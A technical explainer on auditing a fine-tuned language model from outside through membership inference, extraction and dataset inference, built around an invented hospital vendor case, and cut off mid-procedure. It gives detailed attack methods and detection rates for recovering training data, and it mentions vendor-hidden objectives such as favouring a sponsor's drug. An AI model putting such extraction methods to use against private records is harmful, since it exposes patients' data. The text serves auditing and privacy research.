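# Recovering a model's training data and objectives through black-box inference attacks

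## What an outside audit of a fine-tuned model asks, and what access it needs

Many organisations use language models that another company, the vendor, has fine-tuned. Fine-tuning means training an existing model (the base model) further on a smaller set of text, or with rewards for certain kinds of answer. The buyer usually gets an interface that accepts and returns text, along with whatever the vendor chooses to disclose about the training. An outside audit tries to use the model's responses to check the vendor's account and fill its gaps. Most of the methods come from research on privacy attacks, in which an intruder tries to learn whose records went into a model.

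In this invented example, a hospital group is considering an assistant that answers patients' questions. The vendor says it fine-tuned an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on 10,000 licensed dialogues between patients and doctors. Some of the group's dialogues leaked a year earlier, and the group suspects they ended up in the training data. It also suspects that the vendor trained the model to favour a sponsor's drug. The group still has copies of the leaked dialogues, and of others from the same months that never left its systems.

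### Token probabilities and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write text, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats the computation on the longer text.

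The same numbers measure how well the model predicts a text that already exists. The loss at position t is the negative logarithm of the probability of the token that really comes next:

loss(t) = −ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44 = 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08 = 2.53. The loss of a whole text is the average over its positions, and a low value means the model predicted the text well. Serving software usually reports the log-probability, which is the loss at each position without the minus sign. The sample output in FuriosaAI's *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs* shows a small model answering a question about the capital of France, where "Paris" has a log-probability of −0.0078 (99.2%) and "Lyon" has −6.0 (about 0.24%).

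### What fine-tuning changes

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so as to lower the average loss on the training text. Fine-tuning on text continues that process with new material. In full fine-tuning every weight can change. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the base model's weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, write the result for one weight matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, as

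W = W₀ + α·BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α scales the addition. The rank r is small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 16, LoRA trains 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, which is less than 1%.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) explains why text in the fine-tuning data leaves a trace. Each training step pushes up the score of the correct next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model currently gives that token. A token at 0.99 gets a push of 0.01, and a token at 0.08 gets a push of 0.92. Only text in the training data receives this push directly, but the model's predictions on other text also change. For example, a model fine-tuned on medical dialogues gets better at medical dialogues in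 general.

Fine-tuning also improves predictions on similar texts outside the training data, enough to make the training texts harder to identify. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model, on Wikipedia text. Where the model's first guess was still wrong, fine-tuning had improved the rank of the correct token at 69% of positions in the training texts and 52% in comparable texts outside the training data. Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, describe the same asymmetry in terms of how much improvement remains possible. Once fine-tuning has converged, the loss can fall only a little further on the training texts but considerably more on new ones.

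A low loss alone doesn't show that a model was trained on a text, because a text such as a standard medical disclaimer has a low loss in any model. The auditor also needs to estimate how easy the text is to predict without that training, using a reference model that wasn't trained on the suspect data. The base model is the natural choice.

Fine-tuning leaves a much stronger trace than the original training does. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) report in their survey *Beyond Data Privacy* that, under rigorous conditions, existing tests for whether a single text was in a model's original training data do no better than guessing. That training typically uses each text only once, among an enormous number of others. Fine-tuning sets are far smaller, and vendors often train on them several times.

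LoRA weakens the trace that training data leaves in a model. In an experiment close to the hospital's case, Wang and Li fine-tuned GPT-2 on up to 10,000 dialogues between patients and doctors. They compared the model's output with the training text on a similarity scale where 0.8 marks a close match. After full fine-tuning on 10,000 dialogues, the median similarity was about 0.7, and with LoRA no output reached 0.8. That result covers only text the model generates without being given a training dialogue, and a test that starts from a known dialogue can work with a much fainter trace.

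### The four questions

An auditor can ask four things about the fine-tuning:

1. Was this record used? A record is a single item, such as one dialogue. It is a member if it was in the fine-tuning data and a non-member if it was not, and the test for this is membership inference.
2. Was this dataset used? Dataset inference pools weak signals from many records, and can succeed where no single record gives a clear answer.
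3. What else was in the data? Extraction gets the model to output training text. Property inference estimates a fact about the dataset as a whole, such as the share of female patients.
4. What was the model trained to do? The auditor looks for the objective, meaning whatever the fine-tuning rewarded or taught, disclosed or not.

An auditor who suspects that a model was trained on a particular record or dataset already has the text to test. For example, a hospital can submit its leaked dialogues and check whether the model responds to them differently from dialogues that never leaked. The answer is yes or no, and the auditor can measure how often the test is wrong by running it on records known to be in or out of the training data.

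For the rest of the data and the objective, the auditor has no candidate to test and must search. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that sampling cannot efficiently cover the space of possible inputs, so results depend on which techniques the evaluator tries. They were writing about dangerous capabilities, but the same difficulty applies here. If the assistant prints a letter with another clinic's name on it, the hospital has possible evidence of what was in the training data, though it would still have to check that the letter is real. The hospital may also find nothing after a week of prompting because it used the wrong prompts.

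The sponsor's drug falls between the two. The hospital has a particular drug in mind, so it can compare what the assistant says about that drug with what it says about rival products. That comparison would miss an objective that nobody at the hospital had thought of, such as discouraging patients from seeking a second opinion.

Ilić and colleagues note that extraction commonly combines searching and checking. The attacker first generates many candidate texts, then applies a membership test to pick out those that probably came from the training data.

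### Measuring how often a test is wrong

A membership test gives each record a score, and the auditor flags every record that scores above some threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that are flagged, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that are flagged.

An auditor might have ten records and know which were in the training data. The five members score 9, 8, 6, 5 and 2, and the five non-members score 7, 4, 3, 1 and 0. A threshold of 5.5 flags three members and one non-member, for a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 20%. Raising the threshold to 7.5 lowers the FPR to zero in this sample, but it also lowers the TPR to 40%.

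A third measure, the AUC, uses no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. The ten records form 25 such pairs, and the member scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUC is 0.80, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

A test with a respectable AUC can still be nearly useless for making an accusation. Ilić and colleagues used a simple test that compared the losses of a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and its base model on short news texts. The AUC was 0.844, but at an FPR of 1% the test identified only 3.8% of the members. Researchers therefore prefer to report the TPR at a low FPR. JetBrains' *Our Research on Membership Inference Attacks and Preventing Privacy Leaks* says that privacy audits are most useful when false accusations are rare. If the hospital tested 10,000 dialogues and the vendor had used none of them,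 an FPR of 5% would still produce about 500 flags, and an FPR of 1% about 100. Proving that a test's FPR is that low is a separate and difficult problem.

These rates also depend heavily on the method of fine-tuning. On news articles, the test that Ilić and colleagues developed caught 99.0% of members at an FPR of 1% after full fine-tuning of Llama-2, but 17.6% after LoRA. For the much smaller GPT-2, the figures were 82.6% and 1.5%. With LoRA on Llama-2, the rate also varied with the kind of text, from 9.4% on Wikipedia text to 46.7% on short news items. The LoRA runs all used a single configuration, so none of these rates carries over directly to a vendor's model. Even so, the hospital should ask early whether the vendor used LoRA. If it did, a negative result on one dialogue is weak evidence that the dialogue wasn't in the training data, because at rates like these the test would usually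 miss one that was.

### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access, where the auditor can only send queries and observe outputs, from white-box access to the model's inner workings and "outside-the-box" access to documentation, code and data. Charnock and colleagues add a grey-box level between black-box and white-box, which includes log-probabilities and the ability to fine-tune. Research on membership tests often defines black-box access differently. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term for a setting in which the attacker receives a score for every token. Readers told that a test needs only black-box access should therefore check whether it needs these scores.

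For an audit of a fine-tuned model, five kinds of access matter most.

| Access | What the auditor can do with it | Questions it opens or strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send prompts, read the replies, repeat | All four, but weakly: record and dataset by repeated sampling, other contents by extraction, objective by studying behaviour |
| Log-probabilities | Compute the loss of a given text | Record and dataset, far more strongly; also sorting genuine training text from invention after extraction |
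| Control of the raw prompt format | Remove the vendor's standing instructions; start from an empty text or from the middle of a reply | Other contents of the data; objective |
| Access to the base model | Correct for how easy a text is; compare behaviour before and after fine-tuning | Record and dataset; objective |
| A fine-tuning interface | Train the model further and see what behaviour emerges | Objective, above all one that the model conceals |

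Commercial interfaces typically return only text, according to *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026). The auditor can still estimate a token's probability by submitting the same prompt many times and counting how often the token comes next. In a thousand draws after "So long and thanks for", the word "all" should appear about 440 times. The estimate is poor for unlikely tokens, however, and the trace of training is strongest at tokens the model failed to predict. A token with a log-probability of −12 appears only about six times in a million draws.

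Sampling settings such as temperature add a further distortion. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. An auditor who does not know the vendor's temperature setting cannot recover the original probability from the replies.

Text-only tests can still detect some training data. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) report an average true positive rate of 42.0% at a false positive rate of 5% on GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku. That is well above chance, but a 5% false positive rate is too high to justify accusing a vendor over a single record.

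To compute the loss of a leaked dialogue, the hospital needs log-probabilities for the tokens of a text that it supplies, but some interfaces report them only for tokens that the model generates. The *OpenAI-Compatible Server* documentation for vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models, lists an option for supplied text called prompt_logprobs. Access to leading closed models is becoming more limited. According to the 3 September 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra supports neither log-probabilities nor custom temperature values.

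Control of the raw prompt matters because a chat service alters what the user types. It wraps each message in formatting markers and puts a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, before the conversation. If the assistant recommends the sponsor's drug, the cause may be a sentence in the system prompt rather than the fine-tuning. An auditor who can remove the system prompt and ask again can tell which is responsible. Control of the raw prompt also helps with extraction. Wang and Li began theirs by giving the model only the marker that opens a text and letting it continue, which an ordinary chat window does not allow.

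The auditor may not need the vendor's permission to use the base model. If the base model is open-weight and the vendor has named the exact version, the hospital can run it on its own machines. The hospital may then have full access to the base model but only text from the assistant. It could compare the two models' answers, but comparing their losses token by token would still require the assistant's log-probabilities from the vendor.

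A fine-tuning interface allows the most intrusive test of the five. Charnock and colleagues report that further training on data the evaluator chooses helps bring out harmful behaviour that ordinary prompts do not reveal. This access is also becoming more limited. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

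Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results reflect how the system would behave in use. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more, and that auditors should disclose what access they had so that others can interpret their results. These positions are compatible, and the hospital has reason to act on both. A vendor that serves an open-weight model with software like vLLM can enable log-probabilities and raw prompts for an auditor without building anything new. If the vendor declines, the obstacle is commercial or legal, and the hospital can raise it before signing the contract.

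## Testing whether a particular record was used

Suppose the vendor has agreed to return log-probabilities, and the hospital wants to know whether one leaked dialogue was in the fine-tuning data. The hospital can run a membership test by computing a score for the dialogue and checking whether it exceeds a threshold. It can set that threshold using dialogues that never left its systems. For a false positive rate of about 1%, it picks a threshold that only 1% of those dialogues' scores exceed. The difficulty is finding a score that depends on whether the model was trained on the leaked dialogue and on little else.

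The hospital also has to decide which tokens to score. Lu and colleagues note that vendors who fine-tune on question-and-answer pairs commonly compute the loss on the answers alone. The hospital should therefore supply the patient's question as context and score only the doctor's reply, because the model may never have been trained to predict the question.

### Loss thresholds and reference models

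The simplest test, the loss attack, flags a record if its loss is below a threshold. It dates from 2018, and in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) found that it was far better at ruling records out than at identifying members. They trained an image classifier on half of a standard set of small photographs, then used the loss to guess which photographs were in that half. The guesses were right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most reliable. Among the 1% with the highest loss, they were always right.

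The same thing happens with text. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, on HealthCareMagic, a collection of medical questions and answers. The loss attack had an AUC of 0.770 but identified only 4.2% of members at an FPR of 1%. Two well-known variants did about as badly. Zlib, which divides the loss by the compressed size of the text to adjust for repetitive text being easier to predict, identified 3.6%. Min-K%, which uses only the least likely tokens, identified 4.6%.

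The next improvement was to compare the loss with that of a reference model, usually the base model:

score = loss(base model) − loss(fine-tuned model)

This correction scores a record by how much its loss falls. An unusual dialogue whose loss falls from 2.9 to 2.3 scores 0.6, while a disclaimer whose loss falls from 0.4 to 0.3 scores only 0.1, even though the disclaimer's loss is far lower. When Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on news articles, the correction raised the AUC from 0.742 to 0.961 and the TPR at 1% FPR from 5.5% to 14.7%. But on HealthCareMagic, Lu and colleagues found that it raised the AUC only to 0.796, and the TPR fell to 1.8%.

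Subtracting the base model's loss corrects for how easy the text was before fine-tuning, but not for what the model has since learned about the whole domain. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, separated this domain learning from the effect of training on a particular document in OLMo 2 1B, an open model with published training data. They repeated a late stage of its training but substituted some documents of their own, choosing one from each matched pair by coin flip. Compared with the original run, the scientific papers they included gained 0.0232 more log-probability per token than the partners they left out. But the papers they left out also gained 0.0421, because the model had trained on other papers. If the hospital set its threshold with ordinary web text, it would risk flagging almost any medical dialogue as training data.

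A better reference would be a model that has learned the domain without seeing the record. SPV-MIA, a 2024 test, is designed to build one without access to the vendor's data. It prompts the fine-tuned model to generate text, trains a reference model on the output, and compares how the two models score the record and a set of paraphrases. Ilić and colleagues estimate that it takes about 42 passes through a model per record, plus training the reference model. It was the strongest of the earlier tests in their comparison.

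### The likelihood-ratio attack

A single reference model gives one estimate of what the loss would have been without the record. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, estimates a range of plausible losses both with and without it:

1. Train many models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the record and half without.
2. Measure the record's loss under each model. Fit one bell curve to the losses from the "in" models and another to those from the "out" models.
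3. Measure the record's loss under the audited model, and divide the height of the "in" curve at that value by the height of the "out" curve.

Λ = p(loss | in) / p(loss | out)

For example, the "out" models might give a dialogue an average loss of 2.40 and the "in" models an average of 2.10, both with a standard deviation of 0.10. Suppose the vendor's model gives it 2.15, which is 0.5 standard deviations from the "in" average and 2.5 from the "out" average. The ratio is e^(−0.125) / e^(−3.125) = e³, so this loss is about 20 times as likely if the dialogue was in the data. The probability that it was also depends on the share of tested dialogues that were in the data. For a standard disclaimer, the two curves almost coincide, so the ratio stays near 1 and the test doesn't flag the disclaimer however low its loss is.

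A version that needs less compute trains only "out" models, which the auditor can do before knowing which records to test. The auditor then estimates how often such models would produce a loss this low, which in the example is 0.6% of the time. Carlini and colleagues found that this version identified at most 20% fewer members than the full one at an FPR of 0.1%. For classifiers, they also replaced the loss with log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the model's confidence in the right answer, because the distribution of this value is closer to a bell curve.

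"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" reports a modest result for LiRA on text. GPT-2 was trained for 20 passes over half of a set of one million Wikipedia sentences, and the attack used 256 other models for comparison. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 1.4% of the training sentences and the loss attack identified 0.1%.

The hospital could in principle run LiRA by fine-tuning the open-weight base model many times on its own dialogues. It would have to guess the vendor's training settings, and its dialogues would have to resemble the rest of the vendor's data. Lu and colleagues say that outsiders rarely have suitable data. LiRA is now most useful to researchers who want to know how well a test could perform with unlimited computing resources.

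### Scoring the tokens the model gets wrong

The newer tests for fine-tuned models need no extra training. They look at individual tokens, where the trace of a record is easier to separate from general improvement. EZ-MIA (the letters stand for "error zone"), which Ilić and colleagues published in January 2026, ignores every position where the fine-tuned model's first guess is right. At each remaining position it computes how far fine-tuning moved the log-probability of the correct token:

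δₜ = ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) under the fine-tuned model − the same quantity under the base model

It then adds up the upward shifts and the downward shifts separately and divides one by the other:

EZ = P / N, where P is the sum of the positive δₜ and N is the sum of the sizes of the negative δₜ

Here is an invented example with five tokens from the middle of a doctor's reply:

| Correct token | Log-probability, base model | Log-probability, fine-tuned model | Shift | Is the fine-tuned model's first guess right? |
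|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | −4.60 | −3.80 | +0.80 | No |
| the | −0.30 | −0.25 | +0.05 | Yes |
| tablets | −3.10 | −2.80 | +0.30 | No |
| before | −2.00 | −2.20 | −0.20 | No |
| surgery | −0.45 | −0.42 | +0.03 | Yes |

The rows for "the" and "surgery" drop out, leaving P = 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 and N = 0.2. EZ is therefore 1.1 / 0.2 = 5.5, so the total upward movement was 5.5 times the total downward movement. A real reply would have hundreds of tokens, and the hospital would compare the reply's ratio with those of replies that never leaked.

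Upward and downward shifts are more evenly mixed in a text that the model was not trained on. Dividing P by N also puts different texts on the same scale. Some texts with many rare words produce large shifts in both directions, but multiplying every shift by the same factor leaves EZ unchanged.

At an FPR of 1%, EZ-MIA identified 66.3% of members on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, compared with 17.5% for SPV-MIA. On Llama-2-7B fine-tuned with LoRA on short news items, it identified 46.7%, compared with 15.8%. At an FPR of 0.1%, the figures were 14.0% and 1.8% for GPT-2, and 14.6% and 1.6% for Llama-2. However, SPV-MIA had a slightly higher AUC on Llama-2 with Wikipedia text, 0.780 compared with 0.771.

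Further experiments on GPT-2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, suggest that the choice of tokens matters more than the exact formula. The AUC was 0.895 using the wrong guesses and 0.797 using the right ones. Counting the share of wrong guesses that had moved upward gave 0.904, slightly better than the ratio. The AUC fell to 0.789 when a smaller relative of GPT-2-XL replaced the true base model as the reference, which gives the hospital a reason to press the vendor for the exact version.

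Length is another source of error. In the same model, the non-members that EZ-MIA wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members. The members it missed were longer than average. The hospital should therefore compare a short reply with other short replies.

Other researchers have found the same pattern. Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026), in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, take the tokens to which the fine-tuned model gives the lowest probability and count how many had an even lower probability under the base model. On Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on clinical notes, their test caught 42.5% of members at an FPR of 1%, against 38.8% for a comparison of the two models over the whole text. On a set of synthetic clinical notes, the figures were 8.2% and 2.7%. The model and the test were the same, so the fivefold difference between 42.5% and 8.2% has to do with the data. *JUMP* (2026) reports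 the pattern in an eight-billion-parameter diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. After fine-tuning on Wikipedia, the model reconstructed members much better at the positions where the base model had been least confident.

### Counting votes across the text

*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* attributes the weakness of averages to the influence of a few extreme tokens. In one experiment, fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B for three passes over 10,000 educational texts reduced the average loss per token by 0.393 for members and 0.331 for non-members. The largest falls were about as common in non-members as in members, because they occurred at specialist terms that recur throughout the domain. The clearest difference was at tokens that the fine-tuned model predicted worse than the base model did, where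 the loss rose less for members.

The paper's test, WBC (window-based comparison), slides a short window along the text and compares the two models' losses inside it. A window counts as evidence of membership if the fine-tuned model has the lower loss. The score is the share of such windows, combined over several window lengths. An extreme token can affect only the windows that contain it, and each window counts equally, however large the difference in loss.

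Suppose that in text A, which has six tokens, the loss falls by 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 (a minus sign means it rose). In text B, also six tokens long, the loss rises by 0.2 at each of the first five tokens and falls by 6.0 at the last, a drug name that appears throughout the training data. The average fall is 0.10 for A and 0.83 for B, so a test based on averages would pick B as the likelier member of the training data. With windows of three tokens, the average loss falls in all four windows of A but in only one of the four in B, so a test that counts such windows would pick A.

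Over eleven datasets, WBC had an average AUC of 0.839 and identified 14.6% of members at an FPR of 1%, compared with 0.754 and 5.2% for the best earlier test. These averages can't be compared with the EZ-MIA results, which come from different models and data. But WBC's analysis points to a possible weakness in EZ-MIA, because one common drug name could inflate the sum P. That would fit the finding by Ilić and colleagues that counting upward shifts worked slightly better than adding them.

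### Probing how much the model could still learn

EZ-MIA and WBC both need a reference model. If the vendor won't say which base model it used, the hospital can use in-context probing, which needs only the fine-tuned model and its log-probabilities. This method estimates how much the model could still learn from a record. Lu and colleagues first measured that directly by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on HealthCareMagic for two passes, then training it a little more on a mixture of new records and ones it had already been trained on. The loss fell by an average of 0.368 on the new records and 0.125 on the old ones.

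An outsider usually can't train the vendor's model, but can put helpful text in front of the question. If C is that added text, the score is

score(C) = ln p(reply | question) − ln p(reply | C, question)

The auditor tries several texts and keeps the lowest score, which comes from the text that most raises the reply's log-probability. A reply might have a log-probability of −120 on its own and −117 with the best added text. Its score is then −3, and the model apparently had little left to learn from the reply. If the added text raised the log-probability to −95, the score would be −25, which suggests the reply is a non-member.

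The added text can be a similar question and answer from a public dataset or a damaged copy of the record itself. For damaged copies, masking between 30% and 70% of the reply worked best. The method only roughly approximates real training. Lu and colleagues compared the improvement from added text with the improvement from a training step and found a rank correlation of 0.547, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

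On HealthCareMagic with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the version of in-context probing that uses altered copies of the record had an AUC of 0.942 and identified 17.2% of members at an FPR of 1%. SPV-MIA identified 3.4%, even though Lu and colleagues gave it a reference model fine-tuned on other records from the same dataset. SPV-MIA did better on Pythia-2.8B with news summaries, identifying 53.1% of members compared with 14.4% for in-context probing. Lu and colleagues attribute this to Pythia being worse at using information in its prompt. A vendor's assistant is likely to be closer to the Llama model, since it is trained to follow instructions.

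### Testing with text output alone

Without log-probabilities, the auditor can give the model part of a record and see how closely it reproduces the rest. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, do this with the first half of the record. They usually sample 50 continuations and compare each with the true second half. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. Coverage is the share of the true second half that lies inside long enough matching runs:

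coverage = (tokens in matching runs of at least L tokens) / (all tokens in the true second half)

If the second half has 40 tokens and a continuation reproduces one run of six tokens and another of four, coverage is 10/40 = 25% for L = 3. For L = 5, only the six-token run counts, so coverage is 6/40 = 15%. The score can be the highest coverage among the 50 continuations, since a model seldom reproduces long stretches of an unfamiliar text by chance. In the experiments, the test improved with more samples and worked best at a temperature near 1.

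Hallinan and colleagues tested the attack on TÜLU, a 2023 family of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and published fine-tuning data. Coverage gave AUCs between 0.72 and 0.85, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for the loss attack, which needs log-probabilities. The non-members came from instruction datasets that TÜLU's developers had tried and left out of the final mixture, so some of the apparent success may reflect differences between datasets.

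Their results on original training data show how large such an effect can be. For GPT-4o, the AUC was 0.83 when the supposed members were Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members were articles from 2024. It fell to 0.55 when they compared old and new versions of the same articles.

In-context probing also has a text-only version. It builds on PETAL, an earlier method that estimates token probabilities from how similar the model's words are to the true ones. Lu and colleagues report an AUC of 0.914 for this version on HealthCareMagic, compared with 0.735 for PETAL alone. Like the coverage results, this AUC doesn't show how well the test works at a low false positive rate.

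### Repetition, dataset size and LoRA

Repeated training makes a record much easier to detect. When Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2-XL on 1,000 news articles, EZ-MIA detected 54.1% of members at an FPR of 1% after one pass and 90.2% after three. Records are harder to detect when the training dataset is larger. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned with LoRA, the AUC fell from 0.870 with 10,000 training records to 0.797 with 50,000 and 0.724 with 250,000. The vendor in the example says it used 10,000 dialogues, which is the smallest of these sizes and the most favourable to the hospital.

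How easily a record can be detected also depends on when the model saw it during training. Lu and colleagues split a training set into ten parts and presented them in a fixed order. With a constant learning rate (the size of each training step), the last parts were the easiest to detect. When the learning rate declined towards the end, as it often does in practice, records in the middle were the easiest to detect. A test may therefore detect some of the records a vendor's model was trained on but miss others from the same dataset.

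The choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA has an even larger effect. The EZ-MIA rates given earlier for GPT-2 and Llama-2 on news articles come from a wider comparison by Ilić and colleagues, which also covered GPT-2-XL and a stricter FPR:

| Model | Full fine-tuning, TPR at 1% FPR | LoRA, TPR at 1% FPR | Full fine-tuning, TPR at 0.1% FPR | LoRA, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
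| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% | 96.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% | 98.1% | 4.3% |

For GPT-2 with LoRA, the test did hardly better than guessing. The gap narrows as the models grow.

*Leaky Students* (2026) found a similar gap with a newer model and a different kind of training. It tested Qwen3-1.7B after on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes answers and learns from a stronger model's assessment of them. At an FPR of 1%, the test identified 74.0% of members on medical questions after full fine-tuning and 26.8% after LoRA. For mathematics, it identified 41.8% and 9.8%. LoRA also improved the model less on the medical questions, by 2.5 percentage points compared with 4.0 for full fine-tuning, which may partly explain why it leaks less.

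A vendor that trains a LoRA for longer or with a higher rank may leave a stronger trace. Lu and colleagues found that increasing the rank from 32 to 64 raised the TPR of in-context probing from 5.8% to 9.2%. In *Auditing Training Data in Domain-adapted LLMs*, Mancera, DeAlcala and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA models for eight passes over 15,000 records and obtained AUCs between 0.77 and 0.93. Their method flags a record if it is more predictable to the model than typical synthetic texts on the same subject. However, they tuned the cut-off with 500 records they knew were in the training data, and an outside auditor has no such list. Even with that list, the FPR ranged from 1.5% to 24%.

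### Why original training data is harder to detect

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, asked whether tests do badly on pretraining data because the tests are weak or because there is little to find. They trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters on web text to run LiRA with 128 reference models. They trained each audited model for a single pass over the standard amount of text for its size. The highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model had an AUC of 0.553.

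The scores improved when training departed from ordinary practice. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. The total amount of training was the same, so the difference came from training on each text twice.

Banaei and colleagues got a similar result with an even better reference. They repeated an official OLMo training run and changed only selected documents, so the original model served as an almost exact example of what training without those documents would have produced. No real auditor has such a comparison. For documents that appeared once in training, the AUC was 0.767, and the test caught 3.8% of members at an FPR of 1%. Setting a separate threshold for each type of text raised the share caught to 16.5%. The test caught most of the papers that appeared between four and eight times.

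They also put both versions of OLMo through the developers' full post-training, including instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and 89% of the average effect on log-probability remained. A vendor that trained on the leaked dialogues would therefore not necessarily erase the trace by training the assistant further on other data.

A positive membership test doesn't show that the model can reproduce the record. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members in one model, 713 of which were members. They then estimated how many attempts it would take to get the model to continue each text from its opening. The easiest member to reproduce would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. If the hospital's test flags a dialogue, the hospital has evidence that the vendor used it, but it would need separate evidence that the assistant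 could reveal it to another user.

### Results on newer models

Many of the best-known detection rates come from old, small models. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and has 124 million parameters in the version most of these experiments use, and Llama-2-7B dates from 2023. The largest models now have trillions of parameters. Ilić and colleagues also tested three models from 2025, all fine-tuned with LoRA for three passes over 10,000 records. The table gives the TPR of EZ-MIA at an FPR of 1%:

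| Model | Company emails | Medical research abstracts | German web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.8% | 4.6% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3.3% | 46.4% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.4% | 6.5% | 7.4% |

In all of these cases, EZ-MIA had the highest AUC of the five tests Ilić and colleagues ran, but most of the detection rates are low. On the emails, it had an AUC of 0.871 against Qwen3-14B, with a TPR of 3.4%. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since the eight-billion-parameter model leaked far more about the medical abstracts than the larger Qwen model did. The records were also artificial, because the researchers joined consecutive texts and cut them into blocks of 128 tokens. Whole emails or dialogues might give different rates.

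The hospital can get a more relevant estimate by running its own trial. It can fine-tune the vendor's base model on some of its dialogues, hold back others, and see how many of the dialogues used in training each test detects. Repeating the trial with full fine-tuning and several LoRA settings would show how much the detection rate depends on the vendor's fine-tuning method.

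## Testing whether a whole dataset was used

A test on one dialogue will often miss a member, especially after LoRA. But the hospital suspects that the vendor used many of its dialogues, so it can test them as a group. Dataset inference compares the average score of the suspect records with the average score of similar records that the vendor cannot have used.

### Why pooling helps

Suppose the hospital scores each dialogue by how much lower its loss is under the vendor's model than under the base model. In this invented example, the leaked dialogues average 0.33 and those that never left the hospital average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.15 within each group. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a test on single dialogues has an AUC of only 0.56 and catches 1.7% of members at an FPR of 1%.

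The averages of large groups vary much less than individual scores do. A t-test divides the difference between the two averages by its standard error, which is the amount that difference typically varies by chance. With n dialogues in each group and a standard deviation of s,

t = (average of leaked − average of never leaked) / √(s²/n + s²/n)

| Dialogues in each group | Difference | Standard error | t | p-value |
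|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.030 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.0095 | 3.2 | 0.0008 |

The p-value is the chance of getting a t at least this large if there were no real difference between the groups, not the probability that the vendor is innocent. With 50 dialogues in each group, the p-value is about one in six. With 500, it is less than one in a thousand, even though the trace in each dialogue is no stronger.

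*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) introduced the method to help companies show that someone had copied their models. With image classifiers, an owner could be more than 99% confident that a model had been copied while revealing only 50 training images. The paper also analysed a simple classifier trained on 50,000 examples. A test on one example was right about 53% of the time, while a test that pooled the examples was almost never wrong. As the training set grows, the accuracy of the single-example test falls towards 50%, but the accuracy of the pooled test stays the same because the owner has more examples to make up for the fainter trace each one leaves.

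### The standard procedure

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, adapted the method to language models. Their version requires log-probabilities and has five steps:

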